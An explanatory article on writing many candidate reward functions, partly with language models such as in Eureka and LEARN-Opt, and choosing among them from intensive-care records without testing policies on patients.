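# Generating Many Candidate Reward Functions and Choosing Among Them Without Live Testing

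## What a reward function does and why it may have to be chosen from records

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. A designer writes a reward function, a rule (often a short program) that assigns a number to each step the system takes. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. The designer's intentions affect training only through these numbers, so if the reward function gives high scores to the wrong behavior, the system learns that behavior.

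Designers usually find out whether a reward function works by training a system on it and watching the result. In a computer game or simulator, this takes only computing time. But if the trained system would set drug doses for patients or decide what users of a service see, testing it this way exposes people to it. In these cases, designers write several candidate reward functions and compare them on data they already have. Much of the research comes from intensive care, where monitors produce detailed records and a bad decision can kill a patient.

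### A dose set every hour

In septic shock, a severe infection lowers blood pressure so far that the organs receive too little blood. Clinicians raise the pressure with a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that narrows the blood vessels. Suppose a program recommends the dose once an hour. The state is the information about the patient at that hour. In this example it is only the mean arterial pressure, but in a real system it includes dozens of vital signs and laboratory values. The action is the dose for the coming hour. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions for one patient's stay.

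Each hour earns a reward r, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later ones usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value gives most of the weight to rewards in the next few hours. In medicine, γ needs to be set carefully because the most important outcome tends to come last. Seen from the first hour, a 100-point penalty for a death 72 hours later counts as 48.5 points if γ is 0.99 and 0.05 points if γ is 0.9. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy's value as its expected return.

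Suppose that a low dose (0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute) holds this patient's pressure at 67 mmHg and a high dose (0.20) holds it at 82. Two designers each write a reward function. Both functions subtract twice the dose because the drug has side effects. Reward A adds one point for every hour at 65 mmHg or above, and Reward B adds one point for every hour at 80 or above. Over three hours, with γ at 0.9, the returns are as follows.

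| Dose | Pressure | A, per hour | A, return | B, per hour | B, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67 mmHg | 0.9 | 2.44 | −0.1 | −0.27 |
| 0.20 | 82 mmHg | 0.6 | 1.63 | 0.6 | 1.63 |

Training on A leads to the low dose, and training on B leads to a dose four times as large. A third designer might combine them by giving one point at 65 or above plus a bonus at 80 or above. The low dose then scores 0.9 an hour and the high dose scores 0.6 plus the bonus, so the recommendation switches to the high dose when the bonus exceeds 0.3. Few clinicians could say whether the right bonus is 0.25 or 0.35.

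Both thresholds have had serious support. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines recommend at least 65 mmHg for initial resuscitation (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026, *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock*). The latest edition lowers this to 60–65 for older patients, CHEST Physician reports. The French SEPSISPAM trial compared targets of 65–70 and 80–85 and found no significant difference in deaths within 28 days (34.0% and 36.6%, respectively), according to the 2025 update of the German *S3 guideline on sepsis*. The higher target caused more heart rhythm disturbances, but patients with chronic high blood pressure needed less dialysis under it. A designer could reasonably start from either target. The reward published in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) is positive for a mean pressure between 60 and 80 and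 negative below 60, with a further penalty for systolic pressure above 180, so it gives no reward for the 82 mmHg that Reward B is built to reach.

### Training from records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of records, with no new trials. The records show past decisions, which in a hospital are usually those of the treating clinicians. Researchers call the rule behind these decisions the behaviour policy, and they have to estimate it because it is unwritten and varies between clinicians. The training algorithm computes the reward for each recorded hour and learns to predict the return that follows a given dose in a given state. The new policy then picks doses with high predicted returns. A designer can rescore the same records with any reward function that uses recorded quantities, which makes it practical to compare many candidates without testing them on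 patients.

The method has a weakness where the records are thin. If no clinician ever gave a very high dose to a patient at 62 mmHg, the algorithm still produces a prediction for that dose by extrapolation, and a policy that hunts for the highest prediction will tend to land on the ones that err upwards. Offline methods therefore keep the new policy close to the recorded decisions. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, do this by training the policy to minimise

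−λQ(s, π(s)) + ‖π(s) − a‖²

Here Q is the predicted return, π(s) is the policy's set of doses in state s, a is what the clinician gave, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours doses with high predicted returns, and the second favours doses close to the clinician's. Training also uses two separate predictors and takes the lower of their estimates, to guard against overestimating returns.

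Confounding is a harder problem. Clinicians give sicker patients more of a drug, so heavy dosing can be correlated with death in the records even when the drug helped. Whether a new policy appears to outperform the clinicians can then depend on how the reward handles confounding. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined this in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. With a standard reward, the learned policy's estimated gain over physicians was 0.0069, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0001 to 0.0140. The positive results were concentrated among reward designs that didn't correct for confounding, and the estimated gains shrank once the researchers applied a correction.

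### Why designers cannot test each candidate live

People usually design a reward by writing it, training a policy on it, watching how the policy behaves, and then rewriting the reward. Each attempt that goes badly puts a bad policy into operation. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained sepsis policies on the records of 7,956 patients. One version, which lacked information about past treatment, recommended a vasopressor at every time point, which they call obviously harmful. They could see this on a chart of recommended doses, without giving any of those doses to a patient. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, give the same reason for judging their ventilator policy on records, which is that a new policy may expose patients to a risk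 that nobody has properly defined.

Experiments on much milder differences can go wrong too. The OPTPRESS trial compared the two pressure ranges from the example above, 65–70 and 80–85, in patients aged 65 and over. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* reports that the investigators stopped the trial early because of excess deaths in the high-target group. Heavier use of vasopressors is one possible explanation, though two other large trials of pressure targets showed no such excess. In OPTPRESS, experienced clinicians aimed for a set target under a protocol, which offers more assurance of safety than a policy trained on an untried reward function.

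OPTPRESS also shows how long testing on patients can take. Clinicians at 29 Japanese hospitals held the assigned pressure for at most 72 hours, but the trial's main outcome was death within 90 days, according to *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*. A designer who rewrote a reward ten times and waited 90 days for each result would need about two and a half years, not counting recruitment. Participants in OPTPRESS gave written consent, while a later study of the trial's data, *High blood pressure-targeted management associated with reduced benefits of higher body mass*, went ahead under a waiver of consent. Researchers can reuse the same records to compare fifty untested policies, but they could hardly ask patients to accept treatment under each one.

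Companies that run chat assistants or recommendation services can experiment on users far more easily, and they do. The objection still applies when the suspected effect is itself harmful, such as growing dependence on the product, and takes months to appear in people who never agreed to the risk. It does not count against a final trial of one carefully vetted policy, either there or in medicine, and Lu and colleagues hope for work that would justify such a trial. Designers lack a live test that is cheap and safe enough to sort through the candidates.

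### How much the choice matters

The choice of reward function matters because sensible ones can lead to quite different policies. The sepsis study by Lu and colleagues is direct evidence of this. Its program chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. The short-term reward was the hourly fall in a predictive model's estimate of the log-odds of death within 30 days, so a drop in predicted risk from 20% to 10% earned about 0.81. The long-term rewards combined survival time with the patient's organ-failure score at the end of the stay, in varying proportions. Every long-term reward produced a policy that recommended high fluid doses more often than the short-term one did, and in one setting the policy recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. Some of this difference may be noise, because repeated training runs that differed only in their random starting point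 also produced different policies, especially under the long-term rewards.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, write that small changes in a reward function can have profound effects on the resulting policies, citing Lu and colleagues. Their own experiment instead tested whether a policy that looks good under one weighting of the goals still looks good under another. They used data from 1,118 intensive-care admissions of Covid-19 patients in the Netherlands, averaging 12.8 days each, to train programs to choose two ventilator settings: the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths and the share of oxygen in the air. The reward had an interim part, based on measures of gas exchange, and a final part, based on death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. Nobody knew the right balance between the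 two parts, so they used six weightings, from 0.25 to 8.

The researchers trained 69,120 models and drew two policies from each, one that could choose any setting and one that could change settings only one step at a time. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well in off-policy evaluation, which uses records to estimate how a policy other than the clinicians' would have done. The researchers then re-evaluated each of those policies under the five weightings it had not been trained on, which combined the same reward components in different proportions, and 44% failed.

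The 44% probably overstates the effect of the weights. The eighth of the 138,240 noisy estimates that were kept because they looked good would include some that looked good by chance, and Roggeveen and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause. One model passed both rounds with excellent scores but was biased against a particular combination of pressure and oxygen, which the researchers thought could disqualify it from clinical use.

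Changing the reward does not always change the policy much. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) describes a system for treating low blood pressure under three reward functions, one based on blood pressure and urine output, one on the estimated probability of death, and one on survival alone. The three policies differed slightly, and all stayed largely similar to what clinicians already did. The reward probably has less effect when a method keeps its policies close to current practice. That closeness is reassuring about safety, but it also limits how much a policy can improve on current practice.

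### Why designers write several candidates

A single reward function is one guess at a goal that experts often have not agreed on. In sepsis alone, Lu and colleagues list earlier studies that rewarded survival at the end of the stay, short-term changes in organ function, or changes in the predicted probability of death. Roggeveen and colleagues found no consensus on the best values for either of their ventilator settings. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, point out that a reward for survival alone treats two survivors as equal even though one may recover fully and the other may leave with severe complications. Writing several candidates lets people examine such disagreements. It also makes it more likely that at least one candidate is good, if single attempts often fail.

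A second candidate reward can also expose a fault in the first. Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies on the same 47,144 intensive-care stays with the same algorithm. One reward penalised only pain, while the other also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight. On stays held back from training, they examined how patients' outcomes varied with how closely the clinicians' doses had matched each policy's. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy went with less pain, which counts as success under that reward, but also with more deaths (a rank correlation of 0.119). Closer agreement with the joint policy went with less pain and fewer deaths (−0.316).

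For patients with many other illnesses, the pain-only policy moved towards more opioids and less of the sedative propofol, while the joint policy did the reverse. Without this comparison, a researcher might have attributed the extra deaths under the pain-only policy to how ill the patients were. The correlations are modest and come from observational data, and heavy opioid use may partly reflect that some patients were already dying, so they cannot show that either policy would cause or prevent deaths. Clinicians can still check this pattern before anyone acts on the pain-only reward.

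Language models have made a pool of candidates cheap to write, and Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, generate one in parallel for clinical tasks because they cannot try rewards out on patients. Choosing from such a pool without live testing takes six steps:

1. Fix the yardstick, a measure of success separate from every candidate reward.
2. Write the pool of candidates.
3. Check that the candidates really differ, and replace near-duplicates.
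4. Score recorded trajectories with each candidate and drop those whose scores do not fit the yardstick.
5. Train a policy offline on each remaining candidate and estimate from the records how it would do.
6. Choose one reward function, or keep several.

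## Fixing the yardstick before any candidate is written

The returns of two candidate reward functions have no common unit, so they cannot show which candidate is better. Multiplying every number in a reward by ten multiplies every policy's return by ten but leaves the best policy unchanged. Putting the candidates on the same scale does not solve the problem. In the vasopressor example, Reward A favours the low dose and Reward B favours the high one. Each reward gives a higher return to the policy trained on it, and this will happen with any pair of candidates if training works. Tan and colleagues call direct comparisons between policies trained on different rewards "ill-posed", because standard off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value under one fixed reward. Designers therefore need a yardstick from outside the pool of candidates.

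### Reward and fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished the reward that a system learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it. Fitness applies to a whole history of behavior and can take any form. The optimal reward function r* is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when the system learns from reward r in an environment drawn from some set, and F(h) is the fitness of that history.

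They tested the idea on a simulated animal in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the animal was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, which gave different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04 that was absent from the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst. Results peaked at the 0.04 penalty, and reward functions that valued quenched thirst too highly kept the animal from eating often enough. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later concluded that rewarded behavior can be related to success more or less directly,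 with no sharp line between direct and indirect relationships.

Limits in the learner can explain why a reward other than the designer's goal works better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it, and could not take into account where it had already looked. When the reward was the designer's goal, one point per worm, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than a bird moving at random (0.0060). A reward that mostly favoured actions the bird had not taken recently raised this to 0.0745. A bird that could keep track of the places it had searched reached 0.1153. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm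 from anywhere, no other reward beat the designer's goal.

A program trained on hospital records is also limited, because the records capture only part of a patient's condition and show a death only at the end of a stay. Xu and colleagues draw on this earlier work to justify keeping their clinical rewards separate from fitness. The analogy is only partial, because the bird gained by exploring, which a program trained on fixed records cannot do, and the earlier researchers found good rewards by testing them in simulation. Still, a candidate can do well on the yardstick without resembling it.

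The best reward also depends on the learning algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards on a version of the food-and-water task and found that the rewards' rankings were largely uncorrelated across algorithms and settings. The researchers also asked 30 experts to write a reward for the task, and 53% wrote one whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended, a mistake that a separate yardstick makes visible.

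### What to measure

Death is unambiguous, and hospitals usually record it when it happens on their wards, but choosing the period in which to count it is harder. Xu and colleagues use death before discharge from intensive care because a program can be judged only on what it controls. They argue that penalising a death 60 days after discharge could teach the program that stabilising and discharging a patient is a poor choice. This argument is weaker for a yardstick than for a reward, because the program does not learn from the yardstick. Death within 90 days also covers patients who leave intensive care alive and die soon afterwards on a ward, but many databases stop tracking patients after discharge, and later events unrelated to the treatment add noise.

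An intermediate score gives information about every patient, including the majority who survive. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher totals meaning more organ failure. But the cardiovascular grade rises with the vasopressor dose, so a policy that gives less of the drug can improve the score even if the patient is no better. Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches by adding one point for survival to the share of time the SOFA score stays close to its level at admission. That share cannot exceed one, so no patient who died can outscore one who survived.

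A yardstick could instead measure how closely a policy follows expert demonstrations, which the records already contain. But the clinicians would then get a perfect score by definition, so no policy could score higher. Tan and colleagues point out that clinicians' decisions are often not close to optimal, because expertise, hospital protocols and patients vary.

Experts who cannot write a formula for success can often say which of two patients' stays went better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric that compares a person's preferences between sets of trajectories with the preferences implied by a reward function. The metric can mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. Raters also disagree more about some qualities than others. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated recordings of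 simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot completed its task but only 0.54 on whether it moved naturally. Collecting preferences also takes a lot of expert time, because a hundred trajectories form 4,950 pairs.

### Learning a sepsis objective from discharge summaries

Hospitals already hold many written judgements of how a patient's stay went. Tan and colleagues used them to learn a reward for sepsis treatment, which covered doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. Their main dataset contained 25,370 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, each with a discharge summary. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5:

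- 1: death after a rapid and possibly avoidable decline
- 2: death after a long or largely irreversible decline
- 3: survival with severe unresolved complications
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how informative the summary was about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave the same 1–5 score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed 74% of the time. Agreement on the informativeness ratings was lower, at 49% between the model and a clinician and 52% between two clinicians.

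The researchers then formed pairs of stays and treated the one with the higher score as preferred. A neural network assigned a reward to each four-hour step, based on 48 clinical variables and the two doses. If R is the sum of these rewards over a stay, the modelled probability that stay i is better than stay j is

P(i ≻ j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

For each pair in which i has the higher score, training reduces

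w · log(1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

With w = 1 and m = 0, this is −log P(i ≻ j). The weight w is the difference in scores multiplied by both informativeness ratings. If the ratings are 0.9 and 0.8, a pair with scores of 5 and 2 has a weight of 2.16 and a pair with scores of 5 and 4 has a weight of 0.72. The margin m also grows with the difference in scores, which pushes the rewards of stays with very different scores further apart.

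The learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the language model's scores on stays held back from training. The table shows how the learned reward and three hand-written rewards correlate with patient outcomes. NEWS2 is an early-warning score based on vital signs.

| Reward | Days without organ support (first 7) | Death in hospital | Vasopressor use | Better discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
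| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 0.41 |

When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients and repeated the training, no correlation exceeded about 0.12 in size, so the training method alone does not produce the pattern. The last column needs caution because the language model had read where patients went after discharge, which favours the learned reward. The hospital death column also needs caution because a reward given only for survival should match hospital death almost exactly, so its correlation of −0.64 is puzzling.

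Tan and colleagues also trained a policy on each reward, using the same algorithm, and measured how far clinicians' doses were from each policy's. After adjustment for age and severity of illness, each standard deviation of distance from the summary-based policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival-only policy. The association with death was about equally strong for both. Among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, the corresponding figures were 0.59 and 0.52 fewer days without organ support.

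As a check, the researchers included a policy that picked doses at random. Greater distance from this policy was associated with shock ending 4.2 hours sooner, even though its doses reflected no medical knowledge. Some of the associations therefore probably reflect differences between patients, such as how ill they were. The study gives good evidence that a language model can score summaries much as clinicians do, but weaker evidence that the resulting policy would improve care.

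Tan and colleagues used the scores to train a reward, but a team could also use them as a yardstick. The team should then avoid using the summaries to develop candidates, because a reward trained on those scores would have an unfair advantage.

### Writing the yardstick down and splitting the records

A team should fix the yardstick before anyone writes a candidate, because designers who have already seen the candidates' results may choose a measure that favours the one they like, even without meaning to. For the vasopressor program, the yardstick might give one point if the patient is alive at 90 days and up to half a point for the share of the first seven days spent alive without organ support. Clinicians can dispute the half point, but they can see that a patient who survives to 90 days always scores higher than one who doesn't.

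The written version should also specify how to treat missing values and which patients to exclude. Given the findings of Booth and colleagues, it should include the learning algorithm and its settings as well. Published work often omits such details. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trial.

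Experts in the field should then sign and date the document. Before signing, they can rank about twenty recorded stays and compare their ranking with the yardstick's. This check is especially useful if a language model wrote the yardstick, as in the LEARN-Opt system.

The team next divides the records into three parts, for selecting rewards, training policies and final testing. With 10,000 patients, the parts might contain 3,000, 5,000 and 2,000. Nobody looks at results from the last part until the team has made its choice. All of a patient's stays must go into the same part, because stays by the same person resemble each other.

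Suppose 60% of all stays end in survival and one candidate reward gives a bonus for high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. One patient on long-term dialysis has six stays with high creatinine and survives them all. Four other patients have one such stay each, and two of them survive.

If the team splits the records by stay, each part might get three of the dialysis patient's stays and two of the other patients. Survival with high creatinine is then four out of five in both parts, and the test appears to confirm the bonus. If all six of the dialysis patient's stays go into the selection part, survival is seven out of eight in that part and one out of two in the test part. Two stays are too few to show whether the bonus is justified, but the team can no longer mistake one patient's history for independent confirmation.

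Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their trajectories to training and 20% to testing. They kept one intensive-care stay per hospital admission, but a patient with two admissions could still appear in both sets unless the split also grouped admissions by patient.

### Faults in a yardstick

Rare outcomes make a yardstick unreliable. About 15% of patients in the Boston data died, so a test set of 2,000 patients would include about 300 deaths. If only 1% had died, it would include 20, and two or three deaths could reverse the ranking of two candidates. A team can check for this by repeatedly resampling the patients and seeing whether the ranking changes. If it does, the team needs more patients or an outcome that affects more of them.

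Missing measurements can make patients look healthier than they are. Xu and colleagues warn against computing rewards from filled-in values alone, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence that a patient is stable now. A yardstick has the same problem if a team fills gaps with the last known value, because a patient whom nobody has tested recently will appear stable. One warning sign is that scores improve as the time since the last measurement grows. Sometimes an outcome is missing altogether. The Amsterdam database had no discharge destinations, so Tan and colleagues could not use that measure there.

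Hindsight is especially a problem in written notes. Whoever writes a discharge summary knows how the stay ended and may describe the same treatment more favourably if the patient recovered. The summaries in the sepsis study also covered the whole hospital stay, while the trajectories covered at most 72 hours around the diagnosis. An unrelated complication in the third week could therefore lower the score for treatment in the first few days. To check whether hindsight affected the scores, a team can ask clinicians to score some records with the ending removed and compare those scores with ones based on the full notes.

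A yardstick that counts only survival leaves out quality of life, just as a survival-only reward does. The discharge measure used by Tan and colleagues partly corrects this by scoring outcomes from 7 for going home to 0 for hospice or death. But it gives a patient who chose hospice care the same score as one who died in intensive care.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example of a yardstick with a serious omission. In the paper's tests, a simulated robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's standard reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Because contact force is hard to see in a video, experts who check a yardstick should examine the measurements behind some of the highest-scoring trajectories and ask whether they would want a patient to go through those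 trajectories.

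## Writing the candidates in parallel

Once the yardstick is signed and the records are divided, the team can generate its pool of reward functions by sending a language model the same request many times. Each reply is a separate program, written without regard to how any other performed. Because the team can't safely try the programs out, most of the work is in writing the request and checking the replies.

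### From a list of variables to working code

The request begins with a list of the variables in the records. For each one, Xu and colleagues include the mean, the standard deviation, the share of missing values, and the correlations with death and with each treatment. Units and ranges belong on the list too. For the vasopressor program, part of it might look like this (the figures are invented):

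| Variable | Unit | Plausible range | Hours with no new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | mmHg | 20–200 | 3% |
| Lactate | mmol/L | 0.2–30 | 88% |
| Urine output | mL per hour | 0–1,500 | 15% |
| Vasopressor dose | µg/kg/min | 0–3 | 0% |

A mistake about units can ruin a program. A creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL equals 133 µmol/L, so if the records are in µmol/L and the model writes the program for mg/dL, a penalty for creatinine above 1.5 will apply to practically every patient in every hour. The last column shows the model that a reward based on lactate would mostly score old values.

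The team should compute these statistics only from the selection part of the records. Because of confounding, the correlations with death may also lead the model to penalise the vasopressor for the wrong reason in every program it writes.

A reward function rarely needs every variable in the data. Xu and colleagues, whose sepsis data had 46 variables, ask the model several times to pick the important ones and give a reason for each. They keep the variables that the model picks often enough and have clinicians check the choices and the reasons.

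The next step is to fix a code template, so that every program takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, require each program to return the total reward together with its separate components, and forbid inputs that the environment does not provide. In a template of this kind, Reward A from the vasopressor example would be:

```python
def reward(now, dose, after):
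    on_target = 1.0 if after["map"] >= 65 else 0.0
    drug_cost = 2.0 * dose
    total = on_target - drug_cost
    return total, {"on_target": on_target, "drug_cost": drug_cost}
```

A template can also fix part of the mathematics. Xu and colleagues require the form

R = γΦ(after) − Φ(now) − λC(dose)

where Φ is a score of the patient's health, C is the cost of the treatment and λ is the weight on that cost. The model decides what counts as healthy and how far to trust an old measurement. They chose this form to reward improvement, because they expect a rule such as one point for a pressure between 70 and 80 to encourage whatever raises the pressure directly. Reward A is a rule of that kind. A fixed form makes the programs easier to compare, but it also rules out any good reward that does not fit it.

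The team then asks for N programs and runs each one on a few hundred recorded stays. Some will crash or return something other than a number, often because of a missing value. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) automate these checks in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, tests that each program runs and that its output has the right type and shape, and returns any error to the model for repair.

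Other programs run without errors but return the same number for every hour, as the creatinine penalty would, and a constant reward is useless for training.

Programs that use future data are harder to spot. A program might give a bad reward in hour 3 because the patient died in hour 60, which penalizes the early dose for everything that happened in between. To test for this, the team can replace everything after hour 3 with another patient's data and run the program again. The reward for hour 3 should not change. The template above usually prevents the problem because it passes in only the current hour and its result. But some columns contain future information, such as total length of stay or a diagnosis coded at discharge, and someone has to remove them from the variable list by hand.

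Xu and colleagues compared their method with one that deliberately breaks this rule. A language model read each patient's whole stay, including whether the patient survived, and divided 15 points, or −15 if the patient died, among the steps it considered crucial. They concluded that knowing the outcome led the model to make up credit and blame for steps during the stay. A reward for survival at the last step doesn't break the rule, because the outcome is known by then, but Xu and colleagues leave death out of their rewards altogether.

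Repair works well for crashes, but the repaired program has to go through every check again, because a model can fix a crash by making the program return zero whenever something goes wrong. After two or three failed repairs, it is simpler to ask for a new program. The team should also count each type of failure, because if fifteen programs out of twenty fail in the same way, the fault is probably in the variable list or the template.

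Passing these checks shows only that the code works. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows one batch of eight reward programs for a robot that must press a button. All eight passed, but the success rates of the policies trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%.

### Eureka

Eureka largely started the practice of asking a language model for a batch of reward programs. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the robot's state, and GPT-4 wrote 16 programs. The system trained a policy on each program in IsaacGym, a fast robot simulator, and scored the policy with a success measure supplied with the task, such as the distance run. It then returned the best program to GPT-4 with a summary of how each component of the reward had changed during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. Each search lasted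 five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 programs and 400 training runs.

Eureka was tested on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Its rewards did at least as well as those written by the benchmark's own researchers on 24 tasks (83%), and the average improvement was 52%. The human-written rewards had the advantage of training settings tuned to suit them, while Eureka had the advantage of picking the best of 400 attempts. The number of attempts the human designers made is unknown.

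Ma and colleagues also tested how much the feedback helped. When they gave GPT-4 only the success scores, without the summary of the reward's components, the average score on the nine IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%. A single round of 32 programs also did worse than two rounds of 16, which suggests that writing the whole pool without feedback lowers performance.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* repeated this comparison on ten tasks with a robot arm and found a smaller loss. With 16 programs in total, the number of rounds made no clear difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three, which were among the harder ones. With 80 programs, a single round did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight programs. The paper suggests that later rounds add little because most programs are weighted sums and revisions mainly adjust the weights.

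A hospital may therefore lose little by writing all its candidates in one round if the pool is large. But in both studies the researchers found the best program by training on every candidate in a simulator and applying a success measure they already had. A team with only records has neither the simulator nor the training curves that Eureka's feedback summarises, although the PROF method revises programs according to how they rank recorded trajectories.

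### Other sources of candidates

Clinicians can write reward rules by hand. Xu and colleagues used three kinds from earlier research as comparisons: 100 points for survival and −100 for death, a reward for changes in a clinical measure such as the SOFA score, and a combination of the two. Such rules are easy to explain and take almost no work to add to a pool, but they do not always transfer. A published ventilation reward based on ventilator-free days gave too little information on the patients in this study, so the researchers had to replace it.

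Hand-written rules can also serve as starting points. When Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's first round with a human-written reward, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. They suggest that people are better at knowing which variables matter than at combining them. A team could include a clinician's rule in some of its requests to the model, but including it in all of them could spread any mistake in the rule through the pool of candidates.

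A grid of weights is more systematic. The designer fixes the terms of the reward and tries every combination of weights, so five terms with six possible weights each give 7,776 candidates. It is easy to see exactly how any two candidates differ, but if the designer forgot a term, such as urine output, every candidate lacks it. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with an earlier method, Language to Rewards, in which the model only chooses settings for terms that people have defined. Language to Rewards performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complex ones, even though many of its terms came from the human-written rewards.

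A third approach, inverse reinforcement learning, uses demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain the experts' decisions. Ma and colleagues object that demonstrations are expensive to collect and that the resulting reward is a black box. The first objection hardly applies to hospitals, which already have extensive records of clinicians' decisions, but the second still matters because clinicians cannot check a reward they cannot read. The method can also produce a reward that treats a habit as a goal. For example, if a ward raises doses before the night shift because fewer staff will be around, the inferred reward may favor higher evening doses for their own sake.

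Language models can produce ideas that none of these methods would. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively but still performed much better. A reward that contradicts clinical judgement may be a discovery or a mistake, and a hospital team cannot find out by trying it, as they could in a simulator.

### How many candidates to write

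If each program is good with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a pool of N contains at least one good program is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 0.1, a pool of 20 programs has a 0.88 chance of containing at least one success, and 29 programs are enough to raise that to 0.95. Crashes are a minor problem for the same reason. Even if 80% of programs crashed, the chance of all 16 in a batch crashing would be under 3%. Ma and colleagues found at least one working program in the first batch for every task.

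The formula fails when programs share a mistake. Suppose half of all requests contain something misleading, such as a wrong unit, and no program written from them is good. Programs from the other half are good with probability 0.2. The average probability is still 0.1, but the chance that 20 programs from one request include a good one falls to 0.49. Writing 100 programs raises it only to 0.50, because more programs don't help when the request is misleading.

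Dividing the same 20 programs among several requests helps, provided the requests do not share their faults:

| Requests | Programs from each | Chance of at least one good program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.88 |

If twenty rewordings of a request all contain the same wrong unit, they are effectively one request, so the team has to vary something more substantial, such as the model or the variables.

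Shared mistakes can also come from the instructions. *RDA* (2026), which reran Eureka for comparison, used a prompt that told the model to give a large one-time reward for success and to add up weighted components. If that structure suits a task badly, every program has the same flaw.

A larger pool also makes it more likely that some bad candidate will look good by luck. Twenty to thirty programs from several different requests seem a reasonable start, and the team can write more if most of them are near-copies.

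### LEARN-Opt

Eureka needs someone to supply the success measure. Tandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, argue that writing such a measure can be as hard as designing the reward. Their system instead asks users for specifications, such as limits on database delay. It writes 10 programs per round, trains a policy on each, and keeps those whose policies meet the specifications with an average score of at least 0.7.

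LEARN-Opt goes further by having the language model derive the measure of success. The model starts from a written description of the system and the goal, without source code. It writes eight reward programs, and LEARN-Opt trains a policy on each in a simulator and records what the policy does. The model then works out how to measure success and writes code to do so. It repeats this step to produce three evaluators, which vote on the best program. The winning program becomes the basis for the next round, for five rounds in total.

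Cardenoso and Caarls ran the full search ten times and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks. They then retrained on each winning reward with new random starting points and judged the results by measures they had chosen themselves.

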